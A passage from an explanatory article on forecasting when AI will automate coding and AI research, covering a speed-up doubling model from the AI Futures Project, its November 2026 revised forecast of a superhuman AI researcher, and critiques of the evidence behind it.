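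The gap between the last two columns is hard to justify. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every job, yet the 2023 dates are 69 years apart. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites the 2116 date as a reason to doubt early arrival. The reader could as easily have cited 2047 from the same survey, so neither date deserves much weight alone.

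### Modelling the research itself

A third method models what goes into AI research, such as computing power, researchers' labour and the help AI gives them. It can represent AI speeding up its own development, which a simple trend line can't. Its typical weakness is that small changes in uncertain inputs can move the forecast by years.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described a simple version for predicting an "Automated Coder". This is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Let $u$ be the factor by which AI speeds up coding at such a company. If $u - 1$ doubles every $T$ months, the wait is

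$$t = T \log_2 \frac{u_{\text{target}} - 1}{u_{\text{now}} - 1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, used a current speed-up of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The wait is 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which gives spring 2028. With the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in April, the date moves to autumn 2027. With a speed-up of 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, it moves to spring 2030.

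The group also extrapolated time horizons and revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the uncertain values for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that unconscious bias may have affected such choices.

The group's timelines lengthened during 2025. Then, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

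### The forecasts of November 2026

The biggest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given the superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

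Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The team then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and the median date for a superhuman researcher became February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May made the median later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

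A surprise this large could mean that the model was wrong, that METR's estimate was wrong, or both. Keeping only the futures that match METR's estimate assumes that the estimate is right and that the rest of the model still works. The estimate has a wide range, and much of the evidence for it is redacted.

Lifland and colleagues say they have no firm explanation for why their model's forecast missed, and they call their analysis of the miss highly preliminary. They also lack a dependable measure of how much AI speeds up researchers. One of their extrapolations uses employees' own estimates of this speedup, which they warn may be too high. In August, the group had also said that nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough to automate coding, and that the model doesn't treat training data as a separate limit.

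In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects on different grounds that METR's assessment is evidence about automating AI research, but not about whether automated researchers could quickly produce AI that beats experts at everything else. Collecting data in other fields might still take a long time. He also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, less of the acceleration comes from AI than the forecast assumes.

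In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their internal progress. Because small differences in acceleration can change the arrival date a lot, he advises preparing both for superintelligence in 2027 and for a later arrival.
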